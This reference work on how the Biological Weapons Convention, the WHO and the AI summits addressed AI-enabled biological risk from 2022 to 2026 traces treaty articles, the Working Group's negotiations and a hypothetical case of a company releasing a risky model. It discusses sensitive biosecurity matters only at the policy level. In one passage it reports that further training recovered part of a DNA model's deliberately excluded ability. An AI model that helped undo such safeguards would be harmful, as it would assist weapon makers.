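# How the Biological Weapons Convention, the World Health Organization and the AI summits dealt with AI-enabled biological risk, 2022 to 2026

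## The institutions, their mandates and the test for a safeguard

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that an AI system helps someone design, make or use a harmful biological agent or toxin. Between 2022 and 2026 governments discussed it mainly in three settings: the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons; the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency; and a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The BWC is a binding treaty with almost no institutions to implement it. The WHO has staff and a budget, and can make binding rules on a short list of health subjects. The summits produce declarations, which are generally not legally binding.

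### How AI could contribute to biological harm

Two kinds of AI system matter here, and people often confuse them. One is the general-purpose chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text and answers questions in ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), says such models can help biologists by finding and combining scientific information, supporting the planning of experiments, writing code and troubleshooting. They could give the same help to someone who intends harm but lacks the training to cause it alone.

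The other is the biological design tool. Its developers train it on protein or DNA sequences instead of conversation. It predicts what a change to a sequence will do, or proposes sequences that do not exist in nature. Researchers use such tools to look for drugs and vaccines. The tools are harder to use than a chatbot. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, a user often has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write custom scripts and interpret technical output, which takes biological and computing skill.

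The Forum's brief describes two routes to harm. AI may lower the barrier to entry, letting more people use existing biological capabilities, or raise the ceiling of harm, letting skilled people make something worse than they could before. The first risk comes mostly from chatbots and the second mostly from design tools. But this division is weakening because AI agents (systems that plan a task and operate other software to carry it out) have begun to select and run design tools for users who could not do so themselves.

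Anyone using AI to make a pathogen must still obtain materials and do skilled laboratory work. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones. The size of the resulting risk is still disputed.

Who makes these systems also matters to anyone drafting a rule. A small number of large companies build the leading chatbots, and they have added controls that refuse harmful requests. Design tools come from a much wider field. An inventory cited by Chan and colleagues lists 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced more closely, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so anyone could download and alter them. They found no correlation between how much a tool could contribute to misuse and how hard it was to get. According to *International AI Safety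 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), technical safeguards for specialised tools also tend to lag behind those for chatbots. A rule that named only the big chatbot companies would therefore miss most makers of design tools. The practical case for dealing with the matter internationally is that a rule in one country would miss most of the countries where people make these tools.

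### What the Biological Weapons Convention requires

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now binds 189 states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Seven of its fifteen articles are the most relevant to AI.

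Article I commits each state party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins that lack a peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article III bans states from transferring these items to any recipient whatsoever. Its ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing is narrower, covering help to "any State, group of States or international organizations" but not to individuals or companies. UNODA summarises Article III more broadly, as a promise not to assist "anyone" to acquire biological weapons.

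Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the same activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. UNODA (2023) explains in its *Guide to Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention* that, when the article was negotiated, no earlier arms limitation treaty had directly required states to enact domestic legislation. The BWC reaches private people through this article, but only by way of governments.

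Articles V and VI set out what states can do when one suspects another of violating the treaty. Article V commits them to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Article VI allows a state to complain to the United Nations Security Council and requires states to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision to investigate. Three of them (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are also the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold its official papers. Article VII obliges states to assist a party that the Council finds to be in danger because of a treaty violation.

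Under Article X, by contrast, states undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have the right to take part in it. For many developing countries this is the main benefit of membership, and they have long suspected that export controls justified by Article III deny it to them. Proposals before a committee of the 2011 Review Conference, now in the United Nations archive, included a line saying that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. Any proposal to limit access to biological AI tools faces the same objection, because a design tool is the kind of technology whose exchange Article X protects.

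### A ban that turns on purpose

The BWC bans biological agents and toxins unless their types and quantities are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty uses this rule, called the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of banned agents. For example, a hospital may hold a small amount of a toxin that doctors use as a medicine, but a government that made barrels of the same toxin with no medical use for it would be in breach.

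Richard Guthrie, an independent analyst who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion keeps the ban relevant as science advances, and that the ban already covers pathogens and toxins nobody has discovered yet. An organism designed by an AI system would come under Article I as soon as somebody made it without a peaceful purpose. States parties confirmed the article's breadth at the Eighth Review Conference in 2016. They agreed, as UNODA's *Science and technology* records, that it applies to all developments in the life sciences and "in other fields of science relevant to the Convention", a phrase that easily covers computer science.

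So the BWC has no gap in what it forbids, but under the criterion, whether something is forbidden depends on its purpose. Almost every AI model, including nearly every biological design tool, has a peaceful purpose. The fact that a model could help a weapon maker does not alone make it forbidden, just as it does not for a fermenter or a textbook. The criterion makes building the weapon unlawful but leaves open what anybody should do about a lawful product that might help.

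The same feature makes compliance hard to check. An inspector who found a fermenter would still have to establish what it was for, and the BWC has no inspectors. It also has no formal verification, meaning an agreed procedure for outsiders to establish whether a state is complying. In 1994 a special conference of states parties asked an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol that would add one. Negotiations went on until 2001, when the United States rejected the chair's text and the talks stopped. In a draft in the United Nations archive, parts of the definition of a biological weapon are still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that not everyone accepts. According to CBW Events, verification has been perhaps the most contentious subject in the BWC ever since.

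Instead, states parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information through confidence-building measures, which are annual returns on set forms, due by 15 April. According to UNODA's guide, the forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication policies, national legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. None of those headings is about AI. A government that had passed a law on AI and biology could enter it under legislation, and other governments could read the entry, but nobody is responsible for checking whether it is accurate.

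### A small office and a rule of consensus

The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments created the unit after the Sixth Review Conference in 2006, mainly to provide administrative support, and placed it in the Geneva branch of the disarmament office. It began with three permanent employees, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 added one post until 2027. The unit collects the annual returns, services meetings and helps countries that ask. It has no authority to assess an AI model or to tell a government that its laws are inadequate.

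The states parties make the decisions, and they make the main ones at the Review Conference, held roughly every five years. They decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state formally objects. In principle, they can still reach agreement this way. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that few delegations get all they want, but a text can pass as long as each of them thinks the good in it outweighs the bad. The rule also gives every decision the authority of the whole membership. However, it lets any one of 189 governments stop a text for any reason, and drafters who want agreement learn to take out whatever someone dislikes.

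The Ninth Review Conference is an example. It met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, with 137 delegations. A committee went through the treaty article by article but could not agree on a substantive report. On the last day, a draft Final Declaration, which would have recorded common readings of each article, also failed to win consensus. The conference adopted a shorter document of decisions instead. Guthrie, writing a month later in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), called the method "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral", because the conference struck out much of the substance and handed the key decisions to a new body.

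Review Conferences add to the treaty by agreeing on what its articles mean. Because the 2022 conference did not adopt its declaration, the 2016 statement is still the latest agreed reading of how Article I applies to new science. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the third day of the 2022 conference, and states parties have not adopted an interpretation of the treaty since.

### What the Working Group may do

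The new body was the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, open to all states parties. Its mandate stands in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). The group is to work out concrete ways of strengthening the treaty, which may include "possible legally-binding measures", and to recommend them to the states parties. The conference gave it seven topics:

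- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The mandate does not name AI, but AI fits under the second topic, and a proposal about AI laws would fit under the fifth. From the first day, the mandate therefore allowed any delegation to propose testing AI models for biological dangers.

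The conference also decided to develop two standing mechanisms and asked the group to recommend how to set them up. The science and technology advisory mechanism would review new developments and advise states parties, and the cooperation mechanism would support peaceful uses of biology under Article X. The conference decided to develop each mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, so neither was established at that point.

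The group can only recommend measures. It works by consensus, including when it adopts its final report. The report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, or to a special conference if states request one, and that meeting also decides by consensus. Under the group's mandate, measures should support cooperation, research and economic development, "avoiding any negative impacts", and any delegation can cite that phrase to object to controls on technology. The group received fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, sixty in total. It was asked to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but did not.

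A successful Review Conference would not necessarily create new law either. Its agreed understandings influence how the treaty is interpreted, but they do not amend it. Article XI allows amendments, which take effect once a majority of the parties has accepted them, and only for the states that accept them. A binding BWC rule on AI would therefore need a recommendation and then a Review Conference decision, neither of them blocked by any state, followed by the negotiation of a protocol or an amendment and ratification country by country. The phrase "possible legally-binding measures" in the mandate allowed that process to begin.

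### What the WHO can make binding

The WHO has stronger legal tools than the BWC, but for a narrower field. Its Constitution gives the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of its member states, three ways to act. Under Article 19, the Assembly may adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which then binds each country that accepts it. It adopted the tobacco control convention this way in 2003 and the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Under Article 21, it may adopt regulations, which after due notice bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. Under Article 23, it may make recommendations. These are not binding, but Article 62 requires members to report each year on what they have done about them.

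WHO's power to adopt regulations is unusual, and its Constitution limits that power to five subjects: procedures to stop the international spread of disease; names for diseases and causes of death; standards for diagnostic procedures; standards for the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade; and the advertising and labelling of those products. AI models do not fall under any of these. No regulation relies on a reading of the first subject broad enough to cover testing models for dangerous biological assistance, though a lawyer might argue for that reading.

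The main regulation in force under this power is the International Health Regulations of 2005. It requires governments to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, and to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international public health emergency. The duty to notify applies whether the outbreak began naturally, by accident or in an attack, so an AI-assisted attack would trigger it, but only after people had fallen ill. The Regulations do not cover the earlier stage, when an AI model helps the attacker.

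Most WHO publications are a fourth kind of document, technical guidance that its staff write with outside experts. States don't need to vote on it, so the WHO can produce it quickly and on almost any health subject, including dual-use research (legitimate research whose results somebody could also use to cause harm). Guidance creates no duties and takes effect when a ministry, funder or laboratory decides to follow it. A ministry can also turn it into law.

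### What a summit declaration can do in law

A host government calls each AI summit. The summits have no founding treaty, membership or permanent secretariat, and the next host can choose a different subject. The governments present usually issue a declaration at the end.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called, so the title of a summit declaration does not determine its legal status. In the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a joint communiqué could in principle be a treaty. The Court looked at the text's terms and the circumstances in which the governments issued it. Summit declarations are political rather than legally binding when the participants "resolve", "affirm" or "encourage", provide for no ratification and create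 no body to hear disputes. Companies sometimes add their own pledges at these summits, which also have no international legal force unless a government or a contract gives it to them.

A political text can still lead to practical work. The countries at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a series in which over a hundred experts assess the evidence on AI risks, including biological misuse. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, nominated members of its advisory panel, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The series has money and people behind it, but it obliges no developer or government to act on what the experts find.

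### A worked example: a company releases a dangerous model

Suppose a private company in one BWC member state releases a model to the public, and a user in another member state asks it for help with a dangerous pathogen. The model gives assistance that the user could not have found or understood alone.

The BWC does not bind the company, because only states are parties to it. The company's government has not broken Article I, because it has developed no weapon itself, and under the general law of state responsibility a private firm's conduct counts as the state's own only in narrow cases, such as when the firm acts on the state's instructions. Article III does not obviously apply either. The government transferred nothing, the model provided advice, not an agent or equipment, and the person it assisted is neither a state nor an international organisation.

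The remaining provision, Article IV, requires the company's government to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons in its territory or under its jurisdiction. This means at least a criminal law against making such weapons. According to a United Nations compilation (2007), the Sixth Review Conference called on states to adopt legislative, administrative and judicial measures, including penal legislation. Earlier conferences had only invited states to *consider* applying their laws to their own nationals abroad, and only where their constitutions allow it. The user in this example is subject first to the law of the country he is in, which has its own Article IV duty and may not have met it.

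There is a good argument that the company's government must also regulate the model. The article requires states to prevent as well as prohibit, and a law that punishes people after an attack does little to prevent one. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent in another treaty, the Genocide Convention, requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, even though it need not succeed. A government would seem to fall short of that standard if it knew that a product on its territory gave serious help to weapon makers and had the power to stop the release, but didn't. The 2016 agreement that the BWC covers other relevant fields of science also supports the argument for regulation.

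The case against is stronger in practice. No text under the BWC mentions testing or licensing AI models, and UNODA's guide states that there is "no agreed checklist" of necessary measures. Each state chooses its measures in light of its legal system and its view of the risk. The treaty does not set penalties even for making a weapon. A government can therefore reply that its criminal code is enough, and no court or committee under the BWC has the authority to overrule it.

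So the government decides for itself how far its duty extends. The BWC does not oblige it to have the model tested before release, to set a level of biological capability at which release must wait, or to tell other countries what the model did. If the company published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a recall would achieve little because copies would already be elsewhere. Precautions in the model itself may not last either. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data, but a later study recovered a modest part of the missing ability through further training, Chan and colleagues report. A worried neighbour could ask for consultations under Article V. A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI would have to allege that a *state* had broken the treaty, which would be hard to show on these facts.

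If a company built a model solely to design weapons, a government that let the work go on would have a much harder time defending itself under Article IV, because developing a weapon plausibly includes designing it. The more realistic worry is a general product with many good uses and one very bad one. The treaty forbids the harm in that case but doesn't require any particular precaution against it. A country's parliament may require one through national law, but the BWC deserves credit for that safeguard only if a BWC decision led to it.

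### Four questions for a safeguard

Governments produced a large number of pages on this subject between 2022 and 2026, and it would be easy to mistake volume for protection, or to wave all of it away as talk. A fixed test helps with both. An *operative safeguard*, as the term is used here, is a measure in force that names who must act, sets out what they must do about AI-enabled biological risk, and lets someone check that they did it. That comes to four questions:

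1. Is it in force?
2. Who must act?
3. What must they do?
4. Who can check?

The test is this reference's own. No treaty body uses it, and a reader may reasonably prefer a looser one.

Here is an invented rule that passes. *From 1 March 2026, each state party shall forbid companies on its territory to release an AI model to the public until an independent laboratory has tested whether it gives dangerous biological assistance. The state shall send each test report to the secretariat, whose inspectors may visit the laboratory.* Once enough countries have ratified it and the date has passed, the rule is in force. States must then make companies have their models tested before release, and must send in the reports, which the inspectors can check. Passing means only that somebody has a definite duty and somebody else can find out whether they did it, so the rule might still be a poor one. The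 tests could be too easy, or the most dangerous tools could come from universities, which the rule does not mention.

This invented sentence fails the test: *States are encouraged to remain attentive to the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in the life sciences, taking into account national circumstances.* A conference may well have adopted it, and it names states. But it specifies no definite act to check, so no state could be shown to have neglected it. Even a single seminar would count as attention. Changing "are encouraged to" to "shall" would make the sentence binding in form, but it still wouldn't specify what states must do.

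The test does not capture all the good a text can do, as the BWC itself shows. Article I is in force, names states and clearly sets out what they must not do, but nobody can verify that they comply, so as a measure against biological weapons in general it would fail the fourth question. Yet biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared half a century ago, and CBW Events gives the treaty a major part in that. A norm can restrain people without an inspector. Guidance can shape a law ten years later, and a declaration can give an official the backing to start an office that does useful work. Evidence that a text had such effects should count in its favour even if it fails the test, but as evidence of influence, not of a safeguard.

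For the same reason, each of the four answers is worth recording separately. A duty that is in force and names who must comply, but assigns no one to check compliance, would need only one amendment to pass the test, whereas a call for vigilance would have to be completely rewritten.

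## The negotiating record of the Biological Weapons Convention Working Group

The Working Group held nine sessions between March 2023 and August 2026. Richard Guthrie's daily reports are the fullest public account of them. He has covered BWC meetings since 2006 for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network. He summarises the open meetings, talks to delegates in the corridors and puts his own opinions under a separate heading. The United Nations streams the open meetings and posts the working papers that governments submit, so anyone can check much of what he writes.

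The main gap in these sources is what happened in the small groups that met behind closed doors. CBW Events reports that delegations spent most of the last three days of the ninth session in these groups, and Guthrie learned the results from short statements by the diplomats who ran them. Some governments had sent only one person and could not follow everything either, because several groups met at once. When a state objects in closed talks, the others by custom do not name it in open session, which also hides its position.

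Guthrie also seldom describes what working papers propose, and usually lists them by number and sponsor. His silence about AI on a given day is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it, since a government may have filed a detailed proposal on AI models that he had no reason to single out. His reports are much better evidence of which texts the group negotiated, who publicly objected to them and what the group adopted.

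### 2023 and 2024: designing a body for science advice

The United States called the outcome of the 2022 Review Conference a step forward but noted that it lacked some improvements Washington had proposed, according to the statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The plan for science advice shrank most visibly. Each new draft of it in the final week lost more detail as negotiators looked for wording that nobody would oppose, according to CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024). Only one short paragraph survived, and the Working Group had to design the body that would eventually advise governments on subjects such as AI.

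At its first session, in March 2023, the Working Group agreed a schedule that set aside days in only 2023 and 2024 for the two proposed mechanisms, one for science advice and one for cooperation. Guthrie takes this as a sign that governments expected to settle their basic details by the end of 2024.

Delegates spent three days of the second session, in August 2023, on scientific developments and a fourth on the advisory mechanism. On scientific developments, they referred most often to papers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran, and on the mechanism, to papers from the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. They considered two models for the mechanism. One was a small selected panel, like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could take up a new subject quickly and in depth. The other was a body open to experts from every state party, which would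 include more countries and connect better with national governments. Over the following two years most delegations settled on a mixture of both.

The two mechanisms also became politically tied, because Western governments mostly cared about the security side of the treaty and many developing countries about access to biology for peaceful purposes. Neither mechanism was likely to pass without the other, so any later delay over cooperation funds also delayed the body that would look at AI.

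The third session, in December 2023, covered confidence-building and verification. By the fourth, in August 2024, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil had taken over from the first Chair, Flávio Damico, also of Brazil, who had left for another post. The United Kingdom submitted a paper with examples of scientific advances that it thought a review should cover. Guthrie, introducing the day on science, used AI to explain why governments needed such reviews. He wrote that AI had obviously advanced, but that someone still had to work out what the advances meant for the treaty, and that more implications would probably emerge. He published nearly the same passage a year later.

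### The breakdown of December 2024

During 2024 many delegations came to support adopting the two mechanisms at a special conference in 2025 instead of waiting for the Review Conference in 2027. On 8 December 2024, during the fifth session, Meyer issued a draft decision for that conference to adopt.

Iran's delegate had already warned in open session that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed," according to a report for the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Iran wanted the group to carry out its mandate fully and in a balanced way.

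On Thursday 12 December, the second-to-last day, a small group met in place of the morning plenary. Meyer circulated three replacement paragraphs that afternoon, and delegates expected to work late into the night, but Russia then stopped the talks. According to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), Russia's objection concerned whether paragraph 16 of the 2022 conference's decisions also applied to paragraphs 18 and 19, which call for the two mechanisms. Judging by the Chair's reply the next morning, Russia's reading meant that the group had to finish every topic on its agenda before either mechanism could begin.

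Meyer answered on Friday the 13th with what Guthrie calls the most furious speech he has seen in international diplomacy. CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) prints it in full. Meyer opened with a line he attributed to Dostoevsky, "when reason fails, the devil helps". He said an unexpected interpretation had raised questions about the foundations the group had laid that week, and that if the group now waited, the mechanisms would at best "be born old". He said twice that developing countries would suffer most from the delay, and asked whether anyone had learned anything from COVID-19. He ended by apologising to the delegates, saying he had thought the devil was only in the details but now saw that it had got into the room. He spoke of emerging threats but did not mention AI.

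Nearly 40 delegations spoke after him, many to express regret. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference that agreed the disputed text, rejected Russia's interpretation of it. France said it had prepared a declaration for countries that wanted to call a special conference. The United Kingdom, speaking also for the United States, confirmed that the depositaries would convene one if a majority of states parties asked. Belgium, speaking last, asked on behalf of those "not privileged to partake" in the closed talks which country had objected and whether it would repeat the objection in public. Nobody answered. Meyer closed the session, and Russia later claimed to have raised its nameplate before the gavel came down. The group did not even adopt the routine report that records who attended. UNODA follows the custom in its yearbook and writes that "one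 State party" objected.

The following week 39 countries, including the United States, Japan and nearly every member of the European Union, set out their own reading of the mandate in a working paper. The BWC had 187 members, so a majority would have been 94. The paper was not a formal request for a conference, but it suggests how many more governments would have had to support one. Even if a special conference had been held, it would probably have needed consensus to adopt anything. The BWC's rules of procedure allow votes, but states parties have never held one, and most are wary of starting because they might be outvoted on a later issue.

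These disputes delayed the science advisory mechanism, which states could have adopted in 2025, until the Review Conference in 2027 at the earliest, although none of them was about AI.

### The sixth session and the wish to name no technology

The annual Meeting of States Parties, also held in December 2024, scheduled two more sessions for 2025, according to the draft report published by UNODA. Meyer stayed on as Chair. On 28 July 2025 he sent governments a "rolling text", a working draft combining ideas from the first five sessions. They discussed it at the sixth session, from 11 to 22 August.

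*The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that some paragraphs of the section on science named particular technologies, but does not list them. Several delegations urged caution and wanted "technology-agnostic" wording, because the text was supposed to become a conference decision and science would move on. The treaty's own ban, which names no technology, is a precedent for this. But such wording makes a safeguard for AI harder to write. The conference can ask states to review new science and manage its risks without naming AI, but somebody else then has to decide whether that means testing a model before release.

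Many delegations at this session were impatient to have the advisory mechanism, and the debate included the phrase "time to move beyond aspirations". Funding was a concern throughout. The secretariat estimated that a proposed follow-up group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the BWC's annual budget of around $2 million. Guthrie estimated that the full first set of measures would bring total costs to two or three times the current level. Bencini complained of "a complete imbalance" between the risk and the resources governments had been willing to spend on it.

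The session adopted a procedural report but no measures. Guthrie thought the prospects were fairly good because the great majority of delegations agreed on what should happen next. However, he noted that Iran and Russia, which had blocked agreement before, had given no sign that they would join.

### President Trump's verification pledge

A month later, on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead a worldwide effort to enforce the BWC and would build "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for it. The United States had ended the last attempt at verification in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss the subject since, so his use of the word "verification" was itself a surprise to people who followed the treaty.

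Responsible Statecraft reports that the Kremlin replied constructively and wanted the proposal negotiated and written into international agreements. China did not respond to the pledge directly, but in a policy paper of 27 November it repeated its support for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the treaty's members should stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

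There were few details to analyse. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by someone with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, notes that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. It infers from Trump's delivery that the passage came from the prepared text, so the administration had presumably approved it. His improvised remarks dealt with nuclear weapons and with the promise and danger of AI in general.

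Guthrie warned that if several countries shared the system, its developers might train it partly on secret government information, which could then leak. Guthrie also asked whether the accused government, or anyone else, would trust a conclusion if nobody could see how the system had reached it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* identifies a prior problem, that software cannot create a verification regime the treaty's members have never agreed to. It suggests the more modest use of AI to help members collect, compare and interpret the information they already exchange.

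The United States did not submit a working paper on the idea to the Working Group's seventh session in December 2025. Its Geneva mission briefed some delegations beforehand, and on 15 December, the day the Meeting of States Parties opened, it held a lunchtime side event. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, came from Washington with officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy. Guthrie saw DiNanno's attendance as a sign of serious political attention but added that many aspects remained unresolved.

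According to The Trench, DiNanno listed several things AI might do:

- improve the annual confidence-building returns, and help governments gather the information and fill in the forms
- flag research that could cause concern
- monitor supply chains, detect a biological incident early and help trace who was responsible
- strengthen the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

In his last paragraph, he called for "new thinking" on verification but did not connect it to AI. The other officials described uses of AI such as drug development, threat modelling and pandemic monitoring. When a member of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would prove that an AI verification system worked, and how to maintain confidence in it, the speakers avoided the question.

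Most of the items on that list would have governments use AI to monitor biology. The Trench's account does not suggest that the speakers asked governments to test or restrict AI models. DNA screening is the item most relevant to AI-enabled biological risk, because a person with a harmful sequence designed by AI would normally have to order or make the DNA. But the list, presented at a lunchtime event, covers possible uses and places no obligation on anyone. Guthrie's reports of the August 2026 session record American positions on several subjects but do not mention the AI system again. The United States may still have been working on it, since delegations discussed verification that week mostly in a closed group.

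### The end-2025 target

The seventh session, from 8 to 12 December 2025, was the last chance to finish by the date the Review Conference had encouraged. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, warned in a video message on the first day that failure would probably delay any new measures until 2028 at the earliest. Meyer banned general statements and took delegates through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph.

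Delegates had reached page 8 by Tuesday night, and in six hours on Wednesday they got through about another page and a half. They spent a long time on modal verbs, such as whether governments "should" or "may" do something. Western European delegations thought an activity was clearly optional if the text "encouraged" it, but Russia wanted the word "voluntary" added as well. Meyer said he was turning from an optimist into a pessimist.

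Canada suggested speeding things up by dropping any amendment that only its proposer supported, and the Chair adopted the rule. "Consensus here is not a veto", Meyer told the room. The rule helped, but by Friday evening the group had only reached the top of page 21, with about half the text agreed. Russia had spoken more often than any other delegation. Guthrie writes that this was equally consistent with Russia caring about the quality of the report and with Russia running down the clock, and that he could not tell which from his seat.

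Iran's one proposal with a direct bearing on new science was that a biological development with a significant chemical side should fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of the BWC. Guthrie objected that if chemists applied the same logic in reverse, neither treaty would cover anything that mixed the two fields.

The Meeting of States Parties that followed lasted a day. Russia repeated an objection from the two previous years about how observers could take part. This kept the meeting from adopting its rules, and without them it could not discuss anything of substance. A 20-minute break to resolve the dispute lasted 90 minutes. About a dozen delegations then spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. South Africa, speaking for the African states, said the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty. Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing,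 and the final list contained 44 working papers.

### The two sessions of 2026

The group met again from 9 to 13 February 2026. Meyer limited first interventions to three minutes and sent the hardest questions to small groups. Delegations spent much of the week on the advisory mechanism and settled several details of its size and funding, but not who could set up a temporary group of experts on an urgent subject. Some wanted to leave this to the Review Conference, while others worried that a mechanism tied to a five-year cycle could not respond to events. The answer matters for AI because the field moves so fast, although CBW Events does not report that anyone cited AI in support of this argument. When the Russian delegate called the week's work a "first reading" of the text, Meyer firmly rejected the description. Guthrie almost chose "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop" as the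 title of his closing report.

Meyer brought up AI when he opened the ninth session on 17 August 2026, citing recent reports that researchers had used it to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said the convergence of AI and biology was creating new security challenges and important opportunities for science and medicine. He warned that a gap might open between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand how to govern them and prevent misuse, and told delegates that "closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters".

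This is the most direct statement on AI by a Chair in Guthrie's reports from 2025 and 2026. Meyer used it to argue for finishing the draft and did not propose a measure on AI. Guthrie does not record any delegation responding with a proposal of its own. The meeting turned immediately to the paragraphs on the screen, and the first one discussed drew an objection. That afternoon the Chair adjourned early and suggested that everybody go home and "think about if they want to be serious".

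On Wednesday Meyer divided the remaining disputes among groups run by diplomats from India, Norway, Peru, the Netherlands, Canada, South Africa and Pakistan, and several groups brought back text that the full meeting accepted. The session ended on 21 August with a procedural report. Since March 2023 the Working Group had adopted a schedule and several procedural reports, but no recommendation on AI or any other subject.

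### Who disagreed about what

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as having raised objections in recent sessions. He notes that their ministers met a week before the ninth session and promised closer cooperation in international forums, specifically mentioning the BWC. He concluded that it was fair to say a few delegations were holding up the process, because the vast majority of those he had spoken to supported the overall package. That conclusion rests on conversations with delegates who were willing to talk to him. However, his daily reports describe the United States, India, China and several European governments also holding out on particular points.

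Guthrie thinks sanctions and export controls are probably the hardest subject. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, and they regard economic sanctions as incompatible with Article X. Exporting countries want to keep control of the decision because a sale could help a weapons programme. Neither side has moved much in decades. In August 2026 India and Norway led the talks on the subject, and India offered wording taken largely from earlier BWC conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group agreed a paragraph on restrictions after the drafters reworded it to recall what previous Review Conferences had said, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open.

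**Verification.** All sides accepted that the 2027 conference should set up a further working group on compliance and verification, but they differed over what it should discuss. In February the United States wanted it to look only at Article I and Article II, which requires states to destroy any biological weapons they have. Many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to extend to Article X, so that it would also cover whether rich countries were sharing technology. Others pointed out that further articles also contain prohibitions.

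States again disagreed over the words "possible legally-binding measures", even though the 2022 conference had agreed to them. Some held that verification would not work unless it was legally binding, while others thought a binding core could be combined with looser measures. The United States questioned the legal wording in August, less than a year after its president had promised to enforce the treaty. India asked for any arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". By the end of the August session, states had settled nearly all the sub-paragraphs on what the new group would cover, using a compromise that borrowed from Article I.

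States disagreed over how to fund the cooperation mechanism and who could contribute. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said its financial rules made voluntary payments difficult but allowed it to pay a fixed share. India reminded the meeting in August 2026 that the talks had begun with fixed shares for everyone and had moved to donations to reach agreement. The Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute and said that otherwise it was unlikely to give money itself. The United States objected to donors that were not states parties, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool. Guthrie suspected a change of policy in Washington but found the US concerns unclear.

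Russia disputed the status of outside donors. It had long contested what observers may do at BWC meetings. In 2024, according to CBW Events, it accepted six intergovernmental organisations as observers but objected to the European Union's role.

Iran and Russia, with a few others, wanted future BWC bodies to work by consensus as well. Critics objected that this would give each government a veto, and Guthrie observed that the rule's strongest defenders in 2025 included the countries that had used it to block decisions. Governments also disagreed about whether the annual Meeting of States Parties could take decisions or had to leave them all to the Review Conference. In August 2026, Meyer judged both questions too divisive and temporarily took them off the agenda so that the group could work on the rest.

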